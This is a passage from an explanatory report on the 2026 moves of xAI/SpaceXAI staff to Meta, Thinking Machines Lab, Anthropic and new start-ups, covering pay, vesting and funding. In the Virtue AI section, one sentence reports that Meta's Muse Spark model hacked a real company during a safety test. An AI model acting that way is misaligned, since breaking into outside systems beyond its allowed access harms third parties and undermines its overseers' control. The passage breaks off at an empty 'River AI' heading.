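How much 11 people add depends on which group they joined. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in September 2025 that the TBD Lab had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, according to Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025). If that meant 36 people, 11 more would have enlarged the lab by almost a third. MSL as a whole has thousands of employees, according to Field's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. If it has 3,000, 11 more would enlarge it by about 0.4%.

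The TBD Lab has hired more people since September 2025, so the first figure is probably too high for the spring of 2026, even if all 11 went there. Meta's own earlier recruiting is a more useful comparison. Kan and colleagues write that Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers for its new lab by the end of June 2025, in the wave that made its pay offers famous. The 11 hires from a single rival in just over three months come close to that number, though there is no evidence that they were as senior.

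Meta's leaders say that small numbers matter. On a podcast in October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a long memo that Wang sent him in April 2025, when Meta was disappointed with its Llama 4 models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the memo's first principle was "talent density", the idea that a small team of excellent people does better than a big one. Zuckerberg also wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. A lab that had just lost nearly all its founders would be an obvious place for that recruiter to look.

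### Pay

There are no public figures for what Meta paid the 11. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Meta and Google had offered AI researchers large equity packages with accelerated vesting, which let them convert the shares to cash "sometimes within months".

The invented engineer with 18,000 unvested SpaceX shares, worth $1.9 million that spring, would have needed 18 more months to earn them. If Meta gave her $1.9 million in shares that vested over six months, she would have the money a year sooner. She could also sell the shares on most trading days, which SpaceX could not match before its June listing.

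The difference narrowed afterwards. 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026) put Meta's value at $1.7 trillion in November, close to SpaceX's value at its listing, so by then both were very large listed companies that could offer shares.

Listed shares can also fall, and Meta's had lost 6% over the 12 months to mid-May 2026, according to Ashraf. Partly to pay for its AI work, Meta also planned to start laying off 8,000 people on 20 May, six days after the report on the SpaceXAI exits.

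The reported top packages are far larger than the engineer's. The Decoder puts them at up to $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes, according to Field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI was losing people to Meta, so he had an interest in making Meta's offers sound excessive. All these figures concern a few sought-after people, mostly in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what an engineer from the Grok team received a year later.

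Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Witman. Even if it paid all 11 hires $10 million a year each, the $110 million total would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. A good engineer who makes a training run slightly more efficient could easily save enough on chips and electricity to cover their salary.

### The offer to Andrew Tulloch

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate.

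The "up to" figure assumed the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, which relays the Journal's reporting. A hypothetical package shows how a newspaper could describe the same contract with very different numbers. Suppose a company promises someone shares worth $600 million at today's price, plus a quarter more for top performance ratings, for a total of $750 million. If the person earns the full bonus and the share price doubles before they sell any, the package is worth $1.5 billion. With no bonus and a share price 6% lower, it is worth $564 million.

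Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, on terms that neither side disclosed. Some later articles confuse the offer he refused with the one he accepted. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that he left Thinking Machines Lab with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion, but the Journal gave that figure for the offer he refused. He may have accepted more or less. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, calls him one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry.

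### Computing power

Meta also offers researchers a very large number of chips. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis project that Meta will have more computing capacity for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Meta will use part of it to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Even counting only the sites they assign to MSL, they expect its training capacity to be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2027.

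Meta is building five clusters of more than a gigawatt each. One of them, Prometheus in Ohio, links 27 data centres on six campuses, with one campus at least 75 kilometres from the others. That distance affects how engineers can train a model. A signal between chips in the same region of a data centre takes 1 to 10 microseconds, but over 100 kilometres it takes at least 500, because light needs that long to travel through the fibre. Chips that pre-train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so it makes sense to keep them within one region. Reinforcement learning needs less frequent exchange, so engineers can spread it over distant sites.

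The engineers who used Colossus are among the few with experience of such machines. Meta plausibly wanted them for that experience, but no source confirms this.

Why the researchers chose Meta is less clear. A researcher at a university or a small start-up might move there mainly for the chips, but xAI had plenty. By July SpaceXAI was renting out $26 billion worth of chips a year to Anthropic and Google, according to Kan and colleagues. Its own researchers may have had more than they could use, or customers may have been getting chips the researchers wanted. Either way, computing power probably explains less about these 11 moves than about most of Meta's other hires.

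### Short stays at Meta

No public source says whether any of the 11 have left Meta. The earliest arrived in February 2026, so by early December none had been there a full year. Other recruits' experience gives some idea of what can go wrong. Four recent cases ended in under a year:

| Recruit | Previous employer | Joined Meta | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | xAI | Summer 2025 | August 2025 |
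| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Anuj Saharan | OpenAI | April 2026 | By late June 2026 |
| Virtue AI team | Virtue AI | June 2026 | By 2 October 2026 |

Knight is the closest match to the 11 because he also came from xAI. He stayed at Meta for less than a month, then returned to OpenAI, where he had worked before xAI. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed that Knight had belonged to the TBD Lab. Field found that he was the only active member of that group to have left at the time. Another recruit, Avi Verma, also went back to OpenAI within a month, but Meta said he had belonged to the wider organisation.

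The Decoder calls that distinction hair-splitting. The distinction is fair to a point, because the TBD Lab was the group Meta had spent so much to assemble, and losing one of a few dozen members in its first weeks is not a collapse. But Meta nearly lost someone far more important, Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT. He had threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork, according to the Financial Times. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Its spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Zhao had co-founded MSL and led its science from the start.

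Meta responded to the 2025 exits generally by saying that people took too much interest in "seemingly every minute detail" of its AI efforts, as quoted in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. The company said it was "just focused on doing the work". It did not explain why Knight had left, and he gave no public reason.

Saharan worked on data centres and chips rather than models. He was one of three leaders of OpenAI's computing effort who planned to join Meta in April 2026, with Peter Hoeschele and Shamez Hemani, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). By late June he was reportedly back at OpenAI. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that one of the three had already quit because of "culture issues" in Meta's infrastructure organisation. They didn't name the person, who was presumably Saharan.

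Santosh Janardhan, who heads that organisation, announced on 11 November that he too would leave, in early 2027. He joined Facebook in 2009 and helped build its hardware, networks and data centres. Any former xAI engineers in infrastructure may therefore soon work under new leadership.

Tulloch's exit was more orderly. Albergotti's source said he had delayed it until Meta launched Muse, its new AI assistant, which came out on 8 September. He told colleagues the next day that he was leaving, but not where he was going. Meta declined to comment. If he had accepted the reported $1.5 billion offer and it had vested evenly over six years, 11 months of work would have earned him about 15% of it, or roughly $230 million at its highest possible value. The actual sum is unknown. A huge package may not hold someone for long, because even a small part of it is more than most people could spend.

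Meta, by contrast, dismissed the team it had hired from Virtue AI, a start-up that worked on the security of AI systems, after barely three months. It had hired the group in late June, including the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. He added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

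The timing was awkward because, according to The Next Web, Meta's Muse Spark model had hacked a real company during a safety test in August. A company might still part with a group of safety specialists for ordinary reasons, and Song is also a professor at Berkeley, where research is done quite differently than on a product team. Gold's report gives only Meta's explanation, which is therefore hard to judge.

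### New arrivals and unhappy colleagues

Metz started at Meta in late August, seven months after returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab. Nobody has reported his pay, and Meta has not said what he will work on. His arrival shows that MSL could still attract a well-known researcher more than a year after its first hiring wave.

It also points to a weakness in this way of recruiting, since someone who left their last job after seven months may soon leave the next one. Knight, Tulloch and Saharan had also changed employers recently. The former xAI staff may differ, because many had worked there for some time and left only when the lab was in upheaval. SpaceXAI dismissed some of them, and they might be happy to stay at Meta for years.

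Working conditions could change that. In June, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described anger in a 6,500-person unit to which Meta had moved engineers, many of them to label data for its models. Some staff called it "the gulag", and one interrupted a livestream, open to thousands of colleagues, to insult an executive. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

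Kan and colleagues think much more highly of the same project. They say about 3,000 engineers create tasks for reinforcement learning and the programs that check whether a model has completed them. They argue that this is hard intellectual work, and that frontier labs pay more than $5,000 for a single good coding task. Both accounts may be right, since valuable work can still be miserable for people who did not choose it. Nothing suggests that Meta assigned the former xAI staff to the project. But they could see colleagues spending the day writing tests for models, which someone recruited to build models would probably not expect to do.

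Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after Meta asked him to report to Wang. In January he told the Financial Times that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave" Meta. He was not a neutral observer, because he was hiring from Meta for his own company.

These reports don't establish a retention rate for Meta, because news outlets cover departures but rarely cover researchers who stay. The Next Web cites retention rates of 67% for OpenAI and 78% for Google DeepMind, but gives no figure for Meta.

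### What Muse shows

Meta's models improved while it was hiring the 11. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to Kan and colleagues, it did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two freely available Chinese models of about the same age. By that comparison Meta had slipped, because its earlier Llama 3 models were the best of their kind when they came out.

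Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. After a short test, Kan and colleagues rated it about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for general agent work, but Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8. Some of their engineers noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing the problem, and the firm did not plan to move any of its own work to the model. They still thought Meta had the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, though not before the end of the year. One thing that would change their minds was Meta "letting their top researchers walk away". Tulloch left two months later, but they probably meant more than a single departure, and Metz had arrived two weeks before he left.

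The Muse assistant became the most popular free app in Apple's US store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman. This is better evidence of Meta's reach and the product's appeal than of the model's quality, since Meta can promote a new app to its billions of users.

Muse Wonder, released on 12 October, is a better test of the researchers' work. Meta calls it the lab's first frontier-class model. The company had a large financial stake in that description. At a meeting in late 2025, Li, the finance chief, had taken Wang aside "many times" to warn him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

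No source credits any of this progress to people from xAI. They could have contributed little to Muse Spark, because Meta must have finished most of its training by the time SpaceX bought xAI, nine weeks before the model's release. Muse Wonder came out eight months after the purchase and five months after the May count, so anyone who arrived that spring had time to work on its data and reinforcement learning, if not on the pre-training run.

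## Thinking Machines Lab: seven hires while its own founders left

Thinking Machines Lab (TML) hired at least seven people from Musk's lab between February and mid-May 2026. Meta hired 11, but TML is a much smaller company. It had about 140 employees in April, according to TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* (2026), so seven people made up about 5% of its staff. Meta's 11 hires are a far smaller share of its superintelligence division.

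TML was losing people at the same time. By May, three of its six co-founders and almost a third of its founding team had left, and one member of the founding team had gone to xAI.

### What is known about the seven

Nobody has publicly named any of the seven. Their old teams at xAI and their new jobs at TML are unknown too.

In late April, TechCrunch looked through the LinkedIn profiles of TML's recent hires and named 11 of them. They had worked at Meta, Apple, Microsoft and several smaller companies, but the article mentions nobody from xAI. It was mainly about people moving between Meta and TML, so it may have left others out. Some of the seven may also have joined in the three weeks between that article and The Information's May report, or may not have updated their profiles.

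TML says little publicly about its staff and declined to comment for the TechCrunch article. Murati made no public appearances for 18 months until June 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*.

People from xAI could have been useful on two TML projects that spring, though no source connects any of the seven with either. One was Inkling, the first model TML trained from scratch, which it released in July. Someone from Grok's pre-training team could have helped with it. The other was a set of "interaction models", which TML announced on 11 May. According to The American Bazaar, these take in speech and reply at the same time, so a conversation is more like a phone call than an exchange of text messages. An engineer from Grok Voice would already have worked on interruptions.

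### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

TML's most public loss came on 14 January 2026, when Murati wrote on X that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, posted 58 minutes later that Zoph was returning to OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*. Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, were going with him. Metz has since moved to Meta.

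The Next Web wrote in April that Murati had reportedly fired Zoph for what TML described as "unethical conduct". Simo gave a different impression in her post, saying the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

If Simo was right, OpenAI was already recruiting from TML when Murati dismissed Zoph. The accusation against him comes from the employer he was leaving, and OpenAI trusted him enough to put Metz and Schoenholz under him and have him report directly to Simo, according to Fortune. TML dismissed him, but OpenAI had probably been trying to hire him for weeks, so his exit is as hard to classify as many of those at SpaceXAI.

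### Why the counts differ

News outlets give different totals for the people TML lost to each competitor because they counted on different dates and didn't all count the same group. TML's founding team is the 42 early employees it treats as founding members, including the six co-founders.

| Source | Date | Who was counted | To Meta | To OpenAI | To xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | 15 January 2026 | Hires that Simo announced | – | 3 | – |
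| The Decoder | January 2026 | All staff who left in one week | – | 4 | – |
| The Next Web | 21 April 2026 | Founding team | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Business Insider | May 2026 | Founding team | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The January figures differ because Simo named three people, while The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* counted everyone who left TML that week. It found five people, four of whom went to OpenAI.

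Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) has the most complete count. Based on LinkedIn profiles and conversations with four sources, it reports that 13 of the 42 had left. The five people it counts at OpenAI presumably include the three Simo named and two who attracted less attention.

Business Insider counted seven people at Meta and The Next Web five, probably because Business Insider found more of them. TechCrunch wrote on 24 April that Business Insider had reported seven the week before, so the higher figure was already public when The Next Web published the lower one. Business Insider's figures for its three destinations add up to 13, so every founding member it counted as gone had joined a direct competitor.

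The seven who went to Meta include Andrew Tulloch, the co-founder who moved in October 2025, Joshua Gross, who helped build TML's first product, Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak. Business Insider adds an eighth, a well-known researcher who wasn't on the founding team.

Devendra Chaplot was the one who moved to xAI, in March, according to The Next Web. That same month, Musk said xAI was not built right the first time, and the xAI co-founder in charge of pre-training told people he was leaving. Other people were moving from xAI to TML that spring. Chaplot's reasons aren't public, but a lab that has just lost many of its senior people can offer a newcomer a bigger job than usual.

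Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left after all these counts were made. She stepped down in July because of stress and illness, then rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), according to Constantin (2026) in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. Her exit raised the total to at least 14 of the 42. Of the six co-founders, only Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remained.

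### How the one-year cliff made leaving cheaper

TML launched in February 2025, so many of its first employees completed a year there in early 2026 and received the first quarter of their shares. Three people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that this was a natural time to consider outside offers.

Suppose an engineer joined at the launch and was granted 0.1% of the company, vesting over four years. At TML's 2025 valuation of $12 billion, the grant was worth $12 million on paper. If she had left for Meta after 11 months, she would have given up all of it. If she had waited one more month, she would have kept $3 million, so Meta could have offered her $3 million less than at 11 months and left her equally well off.

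Her $3 million stake could also keep growing after she left. If investors later valued TML at $40 billion, her shares would be worth $10 million, minus some dilution from shares TML had issued since. She would earn a salary and listed shares at Meta and still profit if her old colleagues succeeded. Before the cliff, she would have had to give up the TML shares to join Meta.

She may have to pay for the shares first, since Business Insider's headline refers to stock options. A start-up's first employees usually pay a low price, because the company was worth little when it granted their options.

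The cliff was a bigger problem for TML than for a company that has hired steadily for ten years, where a few employees pass their first anniversary every month. TML had hired much of its founding team within a short period, so a recruiter at Meta could guess when dozens of desirable people would become cheaper to hire.

Still, the cliff doesn't explain all the exits. Tulloch left eight months after the launch, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left after 11 months. Some of them may have joined before TML's launch, and co-founders often have different terms, so an outsider can't tell what they gave up. The cliff better explains why less famous people left in the spring. Business Insider's sources considered it a major cause, along with the size of the competing offers.

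Dan Walter, a compensation consultant, told Business Insider that some people who design pay packages now argue that the first shares should vest after five years instead of one. That would keep people longer but make hiring much harder, because few researchers would leave a frontier lab for shares they might lose after four and a half years of work. TML chose a milder response in March, when it advertised a job designing a new system for distributing shares, with a base salary of $250,000 to $425,000.

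If TML gave the former xAI staff its standard terms, those who arrived between February and May 2026 will reach their own vesting cliffs between February and May 2027.

### People in and out

TML hired from Meta while Meta was hiring from TML. TechCrunch found that TML seemed to have recruited more researchers from Meta than from any other single employer. It named six of them:

- Soumith Chintala, now chief technology officer, spent 11 years at Meta and co-created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use to build and train models.
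- Piotr Dollár, a former research director, co-wrote the paper on Segment Anything, a model that picks out the objects in an image.
- Andrea Madotto worked at FAIR on language models that also handle images or sound.
- James Sun worked on both pre-training and post-training.
- Weiyao Wang spent eight years on systems that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text.
- Kenneth Li joined TML in April after ten months at Meta.

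Business Insider adds Kenny Yu, who came from the TBD Lab, so TML was able to hire even from Meta's most expensive team.

The public record of moves up to July 2026 looks like this:

| Other employer | Joined TML from there | Left TML for there |
|---|---|---|
| xAI or SpaceXAI | At least 7 | 1 |
| Meta | At least 7 | At least 8 |
| OpenAI | Possibly 1 | At least 6 |
| Apple, Microsoft and Cognition | At least 3 | None known |

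The possible hire from OpenAI is Jeffrey Tao, who also worked at the driverless-car company Waymo and the coding start-up Windsurf. The hire from Cognition, another coding start-up, is Neal Wu, a founding member of the company who won three gold medals at the international programming olympiad for school students.

The middle and last columns are both incomplete, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give TML's net gain or loss. The middle column leaves out most of the people TML hired. The people in the last column are nearly all founding members, because reporters tracked that group. An engineer who joined TML in the summer of 2025 and quit the following spring would probably not appear in either column.

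TML was growing quickly even as it lost some of its best-known people. A person familiar with the matter told Business Insider that it had more than 150 employees in May, more than four times as many as at its launch. At most 29 of them were founding members, so more than 120 had joined later.

But headcount doesn't measure how much each person matters, and losing a co-founder who chose the company's research direction is very different from losing a new engineer. The seven hires from xAI may also have mattered more to TML than their 5% share of its staff suggests, because they had recently worked on a frontier model and TML had yet to release a model of its own. TML did already have some relevant experience, though, from people who had helped train early versions of ChatGPT.

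### Why join a start-up that pays less?

TML's salaries are high by ordinary standards. Its careers page lists salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 a year for software engineers, according to Business Insider. The lower figure is almost twice the lowest salary in the Grok Imagine advertisement. But TML can't match the largest packages. One founding member who left said that some founding members had received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years. A single $200 million package would use a tenth of the $2 billion that TML raised in 2025.

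Even less prominent staff can get large sums elsewhere. Sam Agre, a recruiter, told Business Insider that TML's employees are so hard to recruit that he writes to them with "$1.5 million in cash and up" in the subject line. That is more than three times the top of TML's salary range.

TML can offer shares in a company that is still fairly small. TechCrunch pointed out in April that its $12 billion valuation left plenty of room to rise compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. If TML reached $40 billion, shares granted at the $12 billion price would more than triple in value.

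The former xAI staff were in a good position to take that chance because many probably kept SpaceX shares they had already earned, which had a market price from June. Someone who owned a few million dollars' worth could still buy a house if the TML shares became worthless.

A researcher may also prefer the work at TML. In a company of 150 people, one person can change how the next model learns, and Murati is likely to know who they are. Both are less likely in a division as large as Meta's. TML also publishes research and lets anyone download its models, so its staff can show others what they did. Some of the seven may, like Ethan He, have wanted to do research they couldn't do at xAI.

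Employees who take TML shares may end up with nothing, because investors usually get paid first. If investors had put $7 billion into TML and a larger company bought it for $7 billion, employees with ordinary shares could get nothing, even though that would be a high price for a company less than two years old. An employee with $1 million in Meta shares would still have $500,000 if Meta lost half its value.

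New hires' possible gain also shrinks as the valuation rises. An engineer who joined in March 2026 may have received shares priced for a $12 billion company. One who joins after a funding round at $40 billion would need TML to reach $133 billion to match the earlier hire's return from the rise to $40 billion.

The other attractions don't always keep people either. A third of the founding team left, even though they joined when the company was smallest and its shares were cheapest, and probably had the most say over the research. Weng's reasons for stepping down also suggest that anyone who left xAI because of the hours may have found TML demanding too.

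### Products and computing power

TML launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets developers adapt freely available AI models to their own purposes, such as answering questions about a company's products. Until July 2026, all the underlying models came from other organisations.

Inkling changed that on 15 July. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and then run or modify it. It has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion for each word fragment, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment, so running a very large model takes much less computation.

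According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), TML admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as a starting point for companies to customise. This makes business sense because a bank that trains a model on its own documents may care more about being able to change it than about its leaderboard rank. A researcher who mainly wants to build the world's most capable model might still prefer a different employer.

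A second generation followed on 5 November. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reports that Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights and uses 17 billion at a time, less than half as many as the first Inkling did. TML planned to release the weights the following week. DoNews labels the article as machine-written, so its details are less reliable than TML's own. Former xAI staff had been at TML for at least five months by then and could have worked on the model, although no source credits them.

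In spring 2026 these people probably had fewer chips at TML than at xAI. TML announced in March that it would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems, but not until early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). In April it signed a cloud deal with Google worth several billion dollars, which gave it access to Nvidia's GB300 chips in the meantime.

### Funding at the end of 2026

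Articles about TML give its 2025 valuation as either $10 billion or $12 billion, and both are right. Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that investors valued it at $10 billion before they put in about $2 billion. The $12 billion figure includes their money.

About nine months after the launch, TML was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Then Zoph and the others left in January, which reportedly unsettled investors. The talks at $50 billion failed, according to DoNews. The exits may have contributed, but TML also had only one product at the time, and $50 billion was about four times its valuation the previous summer.

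Nvidia made what TML called a "significant investment" in March, without disclosing the amount. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that TML was negotiating a new round at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the investment, with existing investor Accel likely to lead. The article's first version said the round would raise $1 billion or more, and many outlets repeated that figure. The Information later changed it to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

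The new details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own backers. As an investor in TML, the firm benefits if people believe TML is worth a lot. Nvidia has a different interest, since TML will spend much of its money on Nvidia's chips. A $40 billion valuation that depends on a supplier for half the cash is weaker evidence of TML's worth than one from investors who sell TML nothing.

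In early November, TML was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. If the round closes on those terms, the new investors will own about 11% of a $45 billion company. By early December, nobody had announced its close, and the latest public headcount was still from May.

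## Anthropic, start-ups and the co-founders: the other destinations

Several people who left SpaceXAI joined companies even younger than Thinking Machines Lab, and a few joined other frontier labs. The 11 co-founders are the easiest to trace because journalists reported each departure.

### The 11 co-founders

Seven of them left within eight weeks of the SpaceX purchase. The dates and roles below come mainly from Nolan and The Next Web.

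| Co-founder | Left | Role at xAI, or earlier employer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 (before merger) | Infrastructure | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February or May 2025 (before merger) | Formerly at Google | Not stated |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 (before merger) | Chief engineer | Investment firm, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 (before merger) | Formerly at Microsoft | Recovery from illness; informal adviser to xAI |
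| Tony Wu | February 2026 | Reasoning | None known |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Research and safety | None known |
| Toby Pohlen | February or March 2026 | – | Not stated |
| Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | Image generation | Epochal |
| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Coding and image generation | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Pre-training | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" | Anthropic |

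"Not stated" means the articles on the person's exit don't mention a next job. Pohlen's date is an inference, based on Nolan not listing him among the departed on 11 February and only Kroiss and Nordeen remaining by mid-March.

At least six of the 11 co-founders have a publicly known next job. Four founded companies, and Kosic and Nordeen joined competing labs. None is known to have gone to Meta or Thinking Machines Lab. Of the seven who left after the merger, only Nordeen is known to have joined a big lab, although The Next Web wrote in March that any of the big labs would pay these people well.

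If the 18 people whom the May count places at Meta and TML include any co-founders, the likeliest are Wu, Ba and Pohlen.

Ba might equally have returned to academia. The American Bazaar wrote in February that he teaches at the University of Toronto, although The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes his professorship there as a previous job. In his farewell post, he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would "likely go live" within twelve months. He also wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the gradients used to adjust a model during training. That sounds more like he was taking a break than that he had already accepted an offer from a rival.

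### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic hired at least two former xAI employees between January and mid-May 2026, according to Ashraf. Nordeen may be one of them. He left xAI on 27 March and joined Anthropic's technical staff in May, according to CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026). The second person's name isn't public.

Nordeen said he had joined Anthropic to "focus on compute", meaning the chips and data centres it needs to train and run its models. He had built supercomputing capacity at Tesla before co-founding xAI. Anthropic gives jobs like his to very senior people, even though his new title sounds junior for a co-founder. The Miami Herald reports that between mid-2025 and early 2026, six chief technology officers of billion-dollar companies took non-management research jobs there.

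Nordeen, who had helped run xAI, announced the move in the same week that Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's new owner. The capacity is at Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. No source connects the hire to the rental deal, but someone who knew how xAI had brought so many chips into service would be useful to a company about to depend on them.

His case is a poor example of poaching. At least a month passed between his exit and his new job, and he praised the xAI team and Musk's vision in his announcement. He wrote that he had got to know Anthropic's staff "over the past weeks", so he may not have had an offer when he resigned.

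Nordeen works on physical capacity, so his hiring also doesn't look like a lab buying a competitor's research secrets. Two more of the five major hires that CRN lists work on physical capacity too. Eric Boyd, a former Microsoft executive, heads infrastructure, and Tim Hughes finds land and electricity for data centres. Only one of the five, the OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, came to work on pre-training, and he had worked at Tesla rather than xAI.

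The two senior people known to have moved from xAI to OpenAI left before the merger. Mike Liberatore, the finance chief, went in 2025. Kosic had returned to OpenAI in April 2024, which OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2024). xAI was then raising $6 billion, and its presentation to investors featured Kosic prominently. That round valued xAI at $24 billion. SpaceX paid $250 billion for the company less than two years later, so any xAI shares Kosic had earned and kept would have risen up to tenfold in value, before accounting for dilution.

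Ashraf does not name the people who joined other frontier labs and names only one of those labs, Anthropic. Some of these people could therefore have gone to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Epochal

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss announced their company, Epochal, on 24 November 2026. It aims to build AI that predicts events. Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026). No other investor has been named. The source of his money isn't public, though SpaceX shares from the merger are an obvious possibility.

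The three had worked together on Grok. According to 量子位's *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), Zhang led pre-training until Musk moved him to Grok Imagine in February, and Zhang also worked with Kroiss on coding models. Zhang and Dai left xAI in the same week in March, and news of Kroiss's exit followed within two weeks. Epochal's team also includes Frank Luan, who led data scaling at xAI, and Alex Bocharoff, a machine-learning engineer who also worked there. According to 林's *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來* (2026), other staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

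The company's first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent browse the web as it was at a chosen moment in the past 30 years. Epochal wants agents to practise forecasting on past events, because waiting for new ones is slow. Forecasting suits reinforcement learning because a prediction is easy to score once the event has happened. An agent could go back to a date before an election, read that day's news and predict the result, and a program would then compare the prediction with what happened.

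This works only if the agent can't look up the answer. Time Portal's search tool therefore returns only pages that existed at the chosen moment. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, shows the saved copy nearest to the date a user asks for, even if that copy is from slightly later. Time Portal rejects a copy made even 72 seconds too late and uses an older one, or reports that the page doesn't exist. The agent also works on a simulated computer whose clock and software match the date.

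Epochal tested this with 347 questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Agents with ordinary web access first answered them before the outcomes were known, and the team recorded the error on each forecast. A few weeks later, once the outcomes were known, agents answered the same questions again under three conditions. The table gives the correlation between the new errors and the original ones, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

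| Access during the second attempt | Correlation with the original errors |
|---|---|
| Time Portal, set to the original moment | 0.98 |
| Today's web | 0.16 |
| No web access | 0.49 |

Agents with today's web made almost no errors because they could find the answers. Those using Time Portal made nearly the same mistakes as in the original test, which is what Epochal wanted. This is good evidence that the simulation is faithful, but the test didn't measure whether practising in it makes an agent a better forecaster.

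Going back decades is also harder than going back a few weeks. A current model was trained on text about what happened after 1998, and resetting the clock doesn't remove that knowledge from its weights. One solution would be to pre-train a model only on text written before the chosen date, work Zhang and Kroiss know well.

Copyright could be another problem. The archive covers more than a trillion pages, and Constantin writes that Epochal has not explained how it gathered them or whether it has licences.

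Zhang could presumably have found a well-paid job instead. In 2023 he told his old university that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were using his research on training neural networks. When he announced the company, he wrote that he believed a small team with a single goal could change the world. He and his co-founders built Time Portal in 90 days. xAI's engineers took about as long to build their first video model, so the founders seem to have kept some of its way of working.

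### River AI

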